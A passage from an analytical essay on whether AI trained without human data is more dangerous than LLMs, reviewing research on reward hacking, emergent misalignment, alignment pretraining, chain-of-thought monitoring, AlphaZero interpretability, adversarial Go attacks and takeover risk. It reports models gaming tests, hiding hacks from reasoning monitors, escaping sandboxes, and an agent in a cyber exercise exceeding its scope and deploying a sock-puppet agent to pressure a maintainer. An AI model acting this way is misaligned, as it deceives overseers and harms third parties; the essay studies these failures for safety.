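| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Articles | Yes | 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs |
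| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Articles | Yes | 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs |
| gpt-oss, both sizes | Articles | No | – |
| Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | Their own trial and error | Yes | About 0% |

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to worsen the models' behaviour by telling them, partway through training, that cheating is a clear sign of a misaligned model. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating and never mentioned the instructions. Their behaviour on the other tests barely changed.

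It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Both models become broadly misaligned when researchers train them on examples of insecure code, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that articles about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of malicious characters, while a model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only the tricks. They also accept that their training may have been too short or badly tuned.

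If they are right about the articles, this kind of misalignment requires both a bad reward and human-style text. A self-taught system would then be less likely to conclude that it is a villain because it had cheated on a test. It would still cheat, though, because the cheating didn't depend on the articles. Cheating also carries over to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat in one setting also cheated on harder programming problems, where cheating accounted for 10–14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

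### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

After pretraining, developers encourage good behaviour by training a model to have a particular character, often from a written list of principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such a character withstands RL that rewards the opposite behaviour. They taught gpt-oss-20b five rules. The three serious ones were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences new to the model, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to see how much of the training had stuck.

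They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without character training, its rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60% in the same time and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward the model for following the rules on some of the other requests only slowed the change, and the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps. Leaving out the rule against harm made little difference to the delay, so that rule had not caused it.

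The models still seemed to retain their rules. They generated arguments that the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without character training.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used some of Yudelson and Ivanov's coding tasks. The character-trained models again learned to cheat, even when a quarter of the training rewarded them for following their rules in conversation. But on simple writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that earns points for each grateful phrase, they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model after the same RL. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the ordinary model lied more. The preference for America often faded, but the preference for cheeses mostly survived.

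So the character partly survived RL, except where the reward opposed it. This may explain why earlier studies disagree. Khursheed and colleagues mention several in which good behaviour lasted through later RL, and note that the RL in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour.

The experiment used one small model and ran character training only once for each set of rules. The opposing rewards were also more direct than a developer's ordinary mistakes would be. The model acquired its character in a short stage after pretraining, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about values that a model learns from trillions of tokens of human writing.

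### How the text itself shapes a model's values

Emergent misalignment became widely known through an experiment that involved no RL. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Marks and colleagues attribute the link between insecure code and malice to pretraining. The effect varies between models. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Olmo model, misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points.

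Developers can also change what the model learns in the first place. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, with the same design and almost the same data, varying only the text about AI. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down.

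| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices on the main questions | Bad choices on questions held back from the added documents |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model did only slightly better than chance. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training data. Other LLMs had written thousands of them for each of the main questions, so the 9% may partly reflect training on material that matched the test. The last column is a fairer test because no documents matched its questions, and the good examples worked just as well there.

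Adding good documents also worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues point out that these documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, whereas a model trained on little text about AI gets no such examples. This is evidence that learning less about deception would not by itself make a system safer, at least if the system has learned nearly everything else from people.

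The effect lasted through the next stage of training. All four models were then trained on examples of good answers and on human-style preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on the good documents. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gives most of the benefit, and general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

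Tice and colleagues did not test RL on problems with checkable answers, which is the kind most likely to reward cheating. They did find that the good documents don't prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained models on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. This did not stop misalignment from spreading when a model later learned to hack, either.

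Some of a model's original state persists even after harmful training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how aligned it would be on particular questions afterward.

### Why the human prior both helps and harms

These results make it hard to treat the human prior as simply a safeguard. A model learns about both honest and dishonest characters from human text, and further training can strengthen either. Because the model links particular behaviour to general character, a few examples of good conduct can make it a generally decent assistant, but a few examples of insecure code can also make it a malicious one. A self-taught system probably wouldn't generalise in this way, so a small mistake in training might have less effect on its behaviour elsewhere, but so might a small correction.

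The experiments also suggest that the protection is weakest where the reward favors breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues' models quickly lost their character in those situations, but kept some of it in situations that the new reward did not cover. In a coding exercise, whether a model lies to a friend or respects a stranger's property has no effect on whether its program passes the tests, so RL puts little pressure on those habits. But when an agent spends years trying to increase a company's profit, almost anything it does to customers, rivals and regulators could affect its reward.

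This is roughly the kind of training in which Byrnes expects human niceness to wear away. The experiments are compatible with his prediction but don't confirm it, since nobody has published a test of RL on such long and open-ended tasks. They do count against the simpler worry that any large amount of RL makes a model ruthless. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat under a reward that favoured it, but they remained decent on the other tests.

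If the reward favours bad behaviour, an LLM and a self-taught agent may both end up behaving badly, though the LLM may take longer. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the system behaves well or badly, the LLM can fall back on habits it learned from people, while the self-taught agent would have only what its environment had taught it. Human data therefore gives the LLM route a limited advantage, which shrinks as developers reward more of the model's behaviour.

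### The models of late 2026

Bad behaviour of this kind has also occurred outside the laboratory. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were turned off. In nine of the 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

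Paul Christiano, who helped invent RL from human feedback, described what appears to be the same incident in a lecture in Toronto that November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A person who maintained the software stood in its way, so the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

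Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found other failures by looking for them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that RL that rewards rule-breaking could be one factor in recent incidents. The model's general skill at hacking, or a misunderstanding of what was real, could also have contributed.

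In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its case that the risk is low depends heavily on the models having reasonably good motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, partly because of experience with earlier models. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates other safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

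METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

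That difference matters because limited ability is the one protection that developers are working to remove. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found catastrophic risk low for July's models, this time from AI that automates research. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

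Christiano was much more pessimistic about what comes next. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his lectures by saying he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military.

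His main worry about training is that it rewards a model for scoring well, whether or not the model wants to help. A model could learn to help people, or it could learn to work out what the grader will reward, which OpenAI's alignment researchers call reward-seeking. The two can look identical in training, and also in tests if the model expects to be graded.

Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1% in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He based this estimate on judgement, not a model. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current method is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and spoke in a personal capacity.

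The newest models look better on some of these measures. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, although in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work. So developers can make a particular kind of misbehaviour much rarer while making their models more capable.

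This is good news for the models' users, and it is evidence against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with capability. It doesn't settle the argument about the future, because Byrnes and Christiano both expect developers to keep fixing visible problems for a while. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

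### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies compares systems with and without human data. Tice and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison, but all four of their models learned from ordinary human text, and none went through the kind of RL that might undo the effects of that text. A better experiment would train otherwise identical systems on different shares of human data and then give all of them the same RL.

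It might work like this:

1. Researchers build a simulated world in which agents gather food, trade and can help or rob one another. A system with no human data can't answer questions in English, so the tests have to measure what it does.
2. They record people playing in this world. One system learns only from its own trial and error, and others start with recordings that make up 1%, 10% or 50% of their experience.
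3. All the systems receive a reward with a known mistake in it. For example, it might count the food in a warehouse when the designers want the food to reach hungry agents.
4. The researchers compare systems when they have reached the same skill, since a weak agent might seem harmless only because it can't do much.
5. They measure how often each system exploits the mistake, and how it treats weaker agents when robbing them would and would not raise its reward.

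People often play games ruthlessly, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the data can matter as much as the amount. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with recordings of considerate players and of selfish ones.

They would also need many runs. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model twice in the same way, and it framed a colleague in 65% of cases after one run and 39% after the other. Two runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but they suggest a standard deviation, s, of about 18 percentage points. With n runs of each system, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

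s · √(2/n)

With two runs each, this is 18 points, which would hide almost any effect. With 20 runs each, it is just under 6, so the researchers could detect a difference of about 12 points. Four systems would need 80 runs. If each run took as long as one of Tice and colleagues' models, about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, the total would be 1.6 million hours. DeepSeek used more processor time than that to pretrain the base model for R1-Zero.

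Training the systems to equal skill would be harder than paying for them. Without human data, AlphaStar never became good enough at StarCraft for such a comparison, so the test would need a world simple enough to learn from scratch but rich enough for agents to treat one another well or badly. There would still be some doubt about whether a result from such a world applied to AGI.

The most useful measurement would be how the gap between the systems changes as RL continues. Suppose the systems that learned from considerate people rob weaker agents less at first. If they still rob less after ten times as much RL, even when robbery increases their reward, human data gives lasting protection that a self-taught system would lack. If the gap closes, human data only delays the problem, and the safety of either route would depend on getting the reward right.

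## Whether people could understand and correct a self-taught system

If a self-taught system had a bad reward, people would need to notice the problem and fix it before it did serious harm. Both would be much harder if a system trained without human data reasoned in ways nobody could follow. AlphaZero is a good test of this worry because it learned chess without seeing a human game. People have spent centuries naming the ideas that matter in chess, so researchers can check how many of them AlphaZero found.

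### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, made this check with help from Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They needed concepts that a computer could measure, and took many from the code of Stockfish, which scores each position separately for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and so on. They added 116 concepts that were more specific, such as pins and forks.

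They then ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity in each of its 20 layers, which comes to 16,384 numbers per layer. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict the concept's score from those numbers:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the layer's activity, and the w's and b are numbers chosen to fit up to 100,000 positions. The researchers then tested the probe on positions it had not seen. For concepts with a continuous score, they measured its accuracy as

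r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an r² of 0.

The board contains all the information needed to work out how safe a king is, so a good r² alone does not show that AlphaZero had learned that concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of the board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board, so the network must have partly computed them.

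The researchers repeated this at many points during training. Many concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, while AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. Its value estimates depended mainly on material at first, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way. Neither the order of development nor the style of play simply repeated the history of human chess.

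This is evidence against the idea that a self-taught system must be incomprehensible. An exposed king loses games whether or not anyone has explained why, so keeping track of king safety helps a system win. For the same reason, a self-taught AGI would probably share many of our concepts about the physical world. It might share fewer of our moral concepts. If people's reactions affected its reward, it would benefit from learning what they consider fair, but it might represent fairness only as a predictor of whether they will cooperate or complain.

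The probes show only a correlation, so the network could contain information about king safety without using it. Their predictions were also usually incomplete, which suggests that AlphaZero's version of a concept differs somewhat from the human one. And because each probe is trained to find a concept that somebody has chosen, probes would miss a dangerous idea that people had never named.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

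Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and find positions where they prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with worse lines that it rejected.
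3. Look for a pattern of network activity that is stronger throughout the preferred line. This pattern is the candidate concept.
4. Test whether the concept is teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it. The weaker version should improve on new positions of the same kind, and by more than it would after training on random positions.
5. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games describe it better than patterns from human games do.

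The third step is a small optimisation problem. If **z**⁺ is the network's activity at some point in the preferred line and **z**⁻ is its activity at the same point in a worse line, the researchers look for the simplest **v** that satisfies

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every point. "Simplest" means that the absolute values of the numbers in **v** have the smallest possible sum, which leaves most of them at zero. The condition is reversed for a concept that AlphaZero is trying to avoid, such as a weakness in its own position.

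The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

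| Grandmaster | Puzzles before and after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 each | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 each | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 each | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 each | 38% | 44% |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for people who were already among the best players in the world, but the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles in the last stage.

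In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good defensive square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it would provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it. The pawn advance weakened Black's king so much that a later queen sacrifice by White would work in one line. The grandmaster had missed the idea but understood it after seeing the calculations, and called it "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept and two of the last four.

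Another concept, using extra space on the board instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn, was harder to learn. A grandmaster who had found the right move in one of the first puzzles rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on general rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never learned to favour.

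The AlphaZero concepts that passed the tests were unusual but not beyond human understanding. We know little about the ones that failed. Many were probably useful in only one position, but some may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach.

The same work offers some evidence that people could correct a self-taught system by changing its internal patterns. The researchers took concepts that people had already labelled, found the corresponding patterns in AlphaZero's network, and strengthened those patterns while it chose a move. When the patterns were reliable, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that called for those concepts. This shows that the patterns affect what AlphaZero does, which the probes did not show. A developer might similarly strengthen a system's concern for some side effect, if the system had a concept of that side effect and the developer could find it.

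All of this is easier in chess than it would be with an AGI, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share a board, moves and a standard for who is winning, and because AlphaZero wasn't trying to hide anything.

### A weakness that nobody noticed

People overlooked a serious flaw in Go programs that were far stronger than human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used RL to train a program to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, which learned mainly by playing against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

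The attacker isn't good at Go. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo form a large ring around a group of the attacker's stones, and then gradually surrounds the ring. A competent human player would see the danger, but KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved. Human experts can learn the strategy and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also works against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker wasn't trained against.

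KataGo probably has this weakness because copies of the same program rarely build such rings against each other, so self-play gave it little practice with them. A program trained on human games might have the same problem, since strong players rarely make large rings either. LLMs are trained on trillions of words of human text, and people still find odd prompts that make them misbehave. So the result is better evidence about neural networks in general than about learning without human data.

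The case still shows how people could misjudge a self-taught system. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents gave no hint of the flaw, and anyone who had watched it beat professionals would reasonably have assumed that it could recognize when a group of stones was in danger. Wang and colleagues discovered the flaw only by training a program to look for mistakes. Developers could test a self-taught AGI in the same way, but only for failures that they could safely provoke.

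Knowing about the flaw hasn't been enough to remove it. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, many rounds of training attacker and defender against each other, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

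This is discouraging because Go is about as easy a case as a developer could hope for. The rules are exact, developers can generate as many practice examples as they want, and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. If a self-taught AGI had a similar gap in its understanding of, say, which chemicals are safe to store together, its developers would have far fewer examples and might not recognise a new variation of the problem.

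The result also supports Byrnes's argument that an agent blocked from using one trick will find another. Under Silver and Sutton's two-level reward, the system would search for whatever raised the reward network's score, much as the attacker searched for whatever beat KataGo.

### Reasoning that people can read

A simpler way for LLM developers to find out what a model is doing is to read its chain of thought. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of thinking in one step. It therefore writes down intermediate results and reads them back, like someone working through a long sum on paper. OpenAI has used these notes to catch misbehaviour while training a new model, though they don't record everything that happens inside the model.

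People can read a model's written reasoning because the model learned to write from people. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily keep that reasoning readable. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and a fixed format, its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese. The rewards didn't penalize mixing languages if the answer was right.

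For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, some of which human annotators had edited. During RL they also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the question was in English and 900 of the model's 1,000 words were in English, the model received a reward of 0.9. Guo and colleagues found that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance. They accepted the loss because it was small, but it means that making reasoning readable can conflict with getting the best results, even in an LLM.

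Someone who knew both of the languages R1-Zero mixed could still follow much of its reasoning. A self-taught system would start with no human language, so its developers would have to teach it one before they could read any of its reasoning.

### Google's accident

Developers might be tempted to use a model's readable reasoning in training, by penalising the model whenever that reasoning mentions cheating. Google once did this by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

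Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

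If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

To see why, suppose a successful hack or an honest success earns 1 point, the grader subtracts 1 point if the reasoning mentions the hack, and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. Hacking openly then earns 0 points, being honest earns 0.3 on average, and hacking silently earns 1. The penalty makes honesty better than open hacking, but silent hacking earns the most, and RL will reinforce it if the model ever tries it.

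This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so monitoring the reasoning remained useful. Google concluded that developers shouldn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They can still read it and use what they learn to fix the task or the grader.

The same problem could arise with a self-taught system that had learned to explain itself in English. If users rewarded reassuring explanations, the system would learn to give them. An LLM at least starts with a habit of writing down what it is working on, because people do this when they solve problems on paper. A self-taught system would learn to explain itself only because of the reward, so there would be less reason to expect its explanations to match its reasoning.

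Current models are becoming harder to monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could get worse.

### Thinking without human language

Silver and Sutton argue that there are better ways of thinking than in human language. They observe that an LLM that writes notes to itself can in principle carry out any computation, given enough steps, but it may be very slow. People developed language to communicate with each other, and it would be a coincidence if it were also the best medium for thinking. Silver and Sutton suggest that a better one might use the system's own symbols or continuous quantities instead of words.

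Writing every step of a model's reasoning down in words clearly discards a lot of information. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The internal activity that produced the token might consist of 7,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 112,000 bits. Passing that activity directly to the next step could therefore carry up to about 6,700 times as much information, though the real advantage would be far smaller because much of that information would be useless or redundant.

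If Silver and Sutton are right, people would lose the easiest way to check a system's reasoning just as that reasoning became better than their own. This could matter in incidents like the one in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

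LLM developers may give up readable reasoning too. In September, many safety researchers were alarmed by news that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs information through part of the network repeatedly. The technique lets the model do more thinking before it writes anything down, and makes it cheaper to run. Kahn reports that several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

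OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use. According to Hashim, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do fairly little in a single step, so Astra presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki's answer is reasonable for this model, but companies will still face commercial pressure to go further.

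Human data gives developers a system that starts with readable reasoning, though they can easily give this advantage up. Someone building an LLM has to decide to do so, and other people can object, whereas a developer who starts from random weights starts without it.

Other ways to follow a self-taught system's reasoning depend a lot on its design. AlphaZero's search produces a list of the moves it considered, in ordinary chess notation, and the grandmasters studied these lists. MuZero also considers sequences of moves, but the positions it predicts need not resemble a board, so people can see what it plans to do more easily than what it predicts will happen. Researchers can turn the futures DreamerV3 predicts back into pictures.

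That last design is promising for safety. If a household robot's plan involved locking someone out of the kitchen, its developers might see the locked door in the robot's imagined future before it acted. But images don't show why the system chose a plan, and they would reveal little about a plan that involved a contract or a lie, or that spanned five years. To keep the safety benefit, the developers would also have to keep this readable design even if another one worked better.

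### Creativity and control

Even with a perfectly readable system, people would face a difficult choice between creativity and control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-Ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this tension in systems that keep producing new things without a fixed end point, such as Clune's algorithm for generating environments. People want such a system because it will come up with things they wouldn't have thought of, but this also means they can't know in advance what it will come up with.

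If the experts at AlphaGo's match had vetoed every move that looked wrong to them, they would have blocked move 37. If they had vetoed only moves they knew to be losing, they would have allowed it, along with any mistake of a kind nobody had seen before. A stricter veto rule gives people more control but allows fewer discoveries. The stakes in Go are low, because the worst result is a lost game.

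*Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth et al., 2025) adds that a system of this kind keeps changing, which makes it harder to keep aligned and predictable. Developers' findings from inspecting it may be out of date a month later. McGrath and colleagues had to train new probes for every saved version of AlphaZero. Sutton wants to build agents that never stop learning. Anyone overseeing them would have to keep repeating that work, and would need to notice when an agent had formed a concept that none of the existing probes covered.

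The tension is much weaker when people can check an idea before they use it, as they can with a proof. A simulation can catch some of the problems with a new way of running a power grid, but the only complete test is to run the grid that way. Silver's advice to use the method where mistakes are small limits self-taught systems to areas where trying a new idea carries little risk.

Elsewhere, better understanding would help, because people could then approve good ideas that they would not have had themselves. The grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's bishop move could see why it worked after reading the calculations. But that required one of the world's best players to study a single position carefully. If an AGI made 10,000 unusual decisions a day and an expert needed ten minutes to understand each one, checking them all would take more than 200 experts working eight hours a day. In practice,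 people would have to check a small sample or rely on other AI systems.

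## Weighing the danger against the effectiveness

A self-taught AGI could be very hard to understand and correct, but trying to build one would pose little danger if nobody ever succeeded. Whether learning from scratch is the most dangerous route to AGI therefore depends partly on how likely it is to work and partly on what people mean by "dangerous".

### Three meanings of "most dangerous"

People could mean the chance of a catastrophe if the route succeeds, which is what Byrnes mostly argues about. They could mean how much the route adds to the total risk from AI, which also depends on whether it reaches AGI before other routes do. Or they could mean how much risk it carries for each unit of benefit. The figures in this example are invented:

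| | Self-taught AI | Human-grounded development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching AGI first | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 60% | 5% |
| Contribution to total risk | 3 points | 4.5 points |
| Chance of reaching AGI first without a catastrophe | 2% | 85.5% |
| Points of risk for each point of good outcome | 1.5 | 0.05 |

A self-taught AGI is 12 times as likely as a human-grounded one to cause a catastrophe here, but human-grounded development adds more to the total risk because it is 18 times as likely to reach AGI first. The self-taught route would add more if its chance of getting there first rose above 7.5%.

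The last row assumes that a good outcome is worth the same on both routes. A good outcome from the self-taught route would have to be worth 28.5 times as much for that route to offer as much benefit for its risk. Silver might argue that a system able to discover knowledge far beyond ours would be worth that. But LLM-based systems have already found a lot of new mathematics, which makes such a large difference harder to believe.

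Someone deciding where to work or invest needs to know how much their own decision changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 60% if the self-taught route reaches AGI first and 5% if the other route does. If new money raises the self-taught route's chance of being first from 5% to 10% and lowers the other's from 90% to 85%, the total risk rises from 7.5 points to 10.25. The self-taught route is therefore the worse one to speed up, even though it initially contributed less to the total risk than the other route (3 points compared with 4.5).

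The risk may continue after one route reaches AGI. Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects LLMs to get there first, and that the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Suppose the LLM route turns out well, someone then has a 50% chance of building a self-taught successor, and AI has by then helped reduce the chance of catastrophe from that successor to 10%. This would add another 4.3 percentage points to the total risk, more than the self-taught route contributed by arriving first.

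### How suddenly it could arrive

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people might get almost no warning. Byrnes thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that LLMs lack and that researchers haven't discovered yet. His evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design has to fit into a rather small genome. Yet with this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, although none of these had much to do with life on the African savannah.

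Byrnes guesses that once an AI of this new kind does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to make it superintelligent. At the high end, a team of 15 could finish in two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid LLM progress in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He expects the step to take at most two years, and a single training run might complete it within a week.

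He expects this because a self-taught system has to work everything out for itself, whereas an LLM gets its early abilities by imitating people. The self-taught system would therefore look useless next to an LLM for most of its development. By the time it could do valuable work that LLMs can't, its developers would already have solved most of the hard problems. They could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

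AlphaGo Zero offers some support. A commenter on the post points out that between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, a version of the program went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best. But earlier Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and AlphaGo Zero's designers had learned from them.

Byrnes also expects training to need very little computing power. He guesses it would take less than a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. He thinks researchers with ten Nvidia H100 processors could take a system from random weights to adult human ability in a couple of weeks. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build one.

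The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but it is weak evidence of how quickly people could improve a first, clumsy version. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses, and they depend on his belief that LLMs will never become superintelligent. He expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, much like search engines, and that assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found, despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. AI that can help with such problems might also help find his simple core of intelligence, which would bring the danger he describes closer.

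### What could slow it down

The same commenter expects a slower arrival. The first version of a new method will probably be inefficient, so it should work on a huge cluster of processors more than a year before it works on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with LLMs or with imitation to get useful results earlier. Either would give people more warning.

The commenter also estimates how much extra computing power the climb from human to superhuman ability might take. In Go, ten times as much computing power seems to raise a self-taught program's ability by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured on the spread among human players. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. The increase needed is then between

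10^(5.5/4) ≈ 24 times and 10^(5.5/2) ≈ 560 times

which the commenter gives as roughly 30 to 300 times. For AI that is matching top human experts, the commenter expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the whole climb would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

How much this would slow things down depends on how much hardware the first skilled system needs. A company could easily buy 300 more gaming cards if the system ran on one, but if it needed one of the world's largest data centres, building 300 more would take many years. So the disagreement is mostly about how efficient the first working version would be, which nobody can measure yet.

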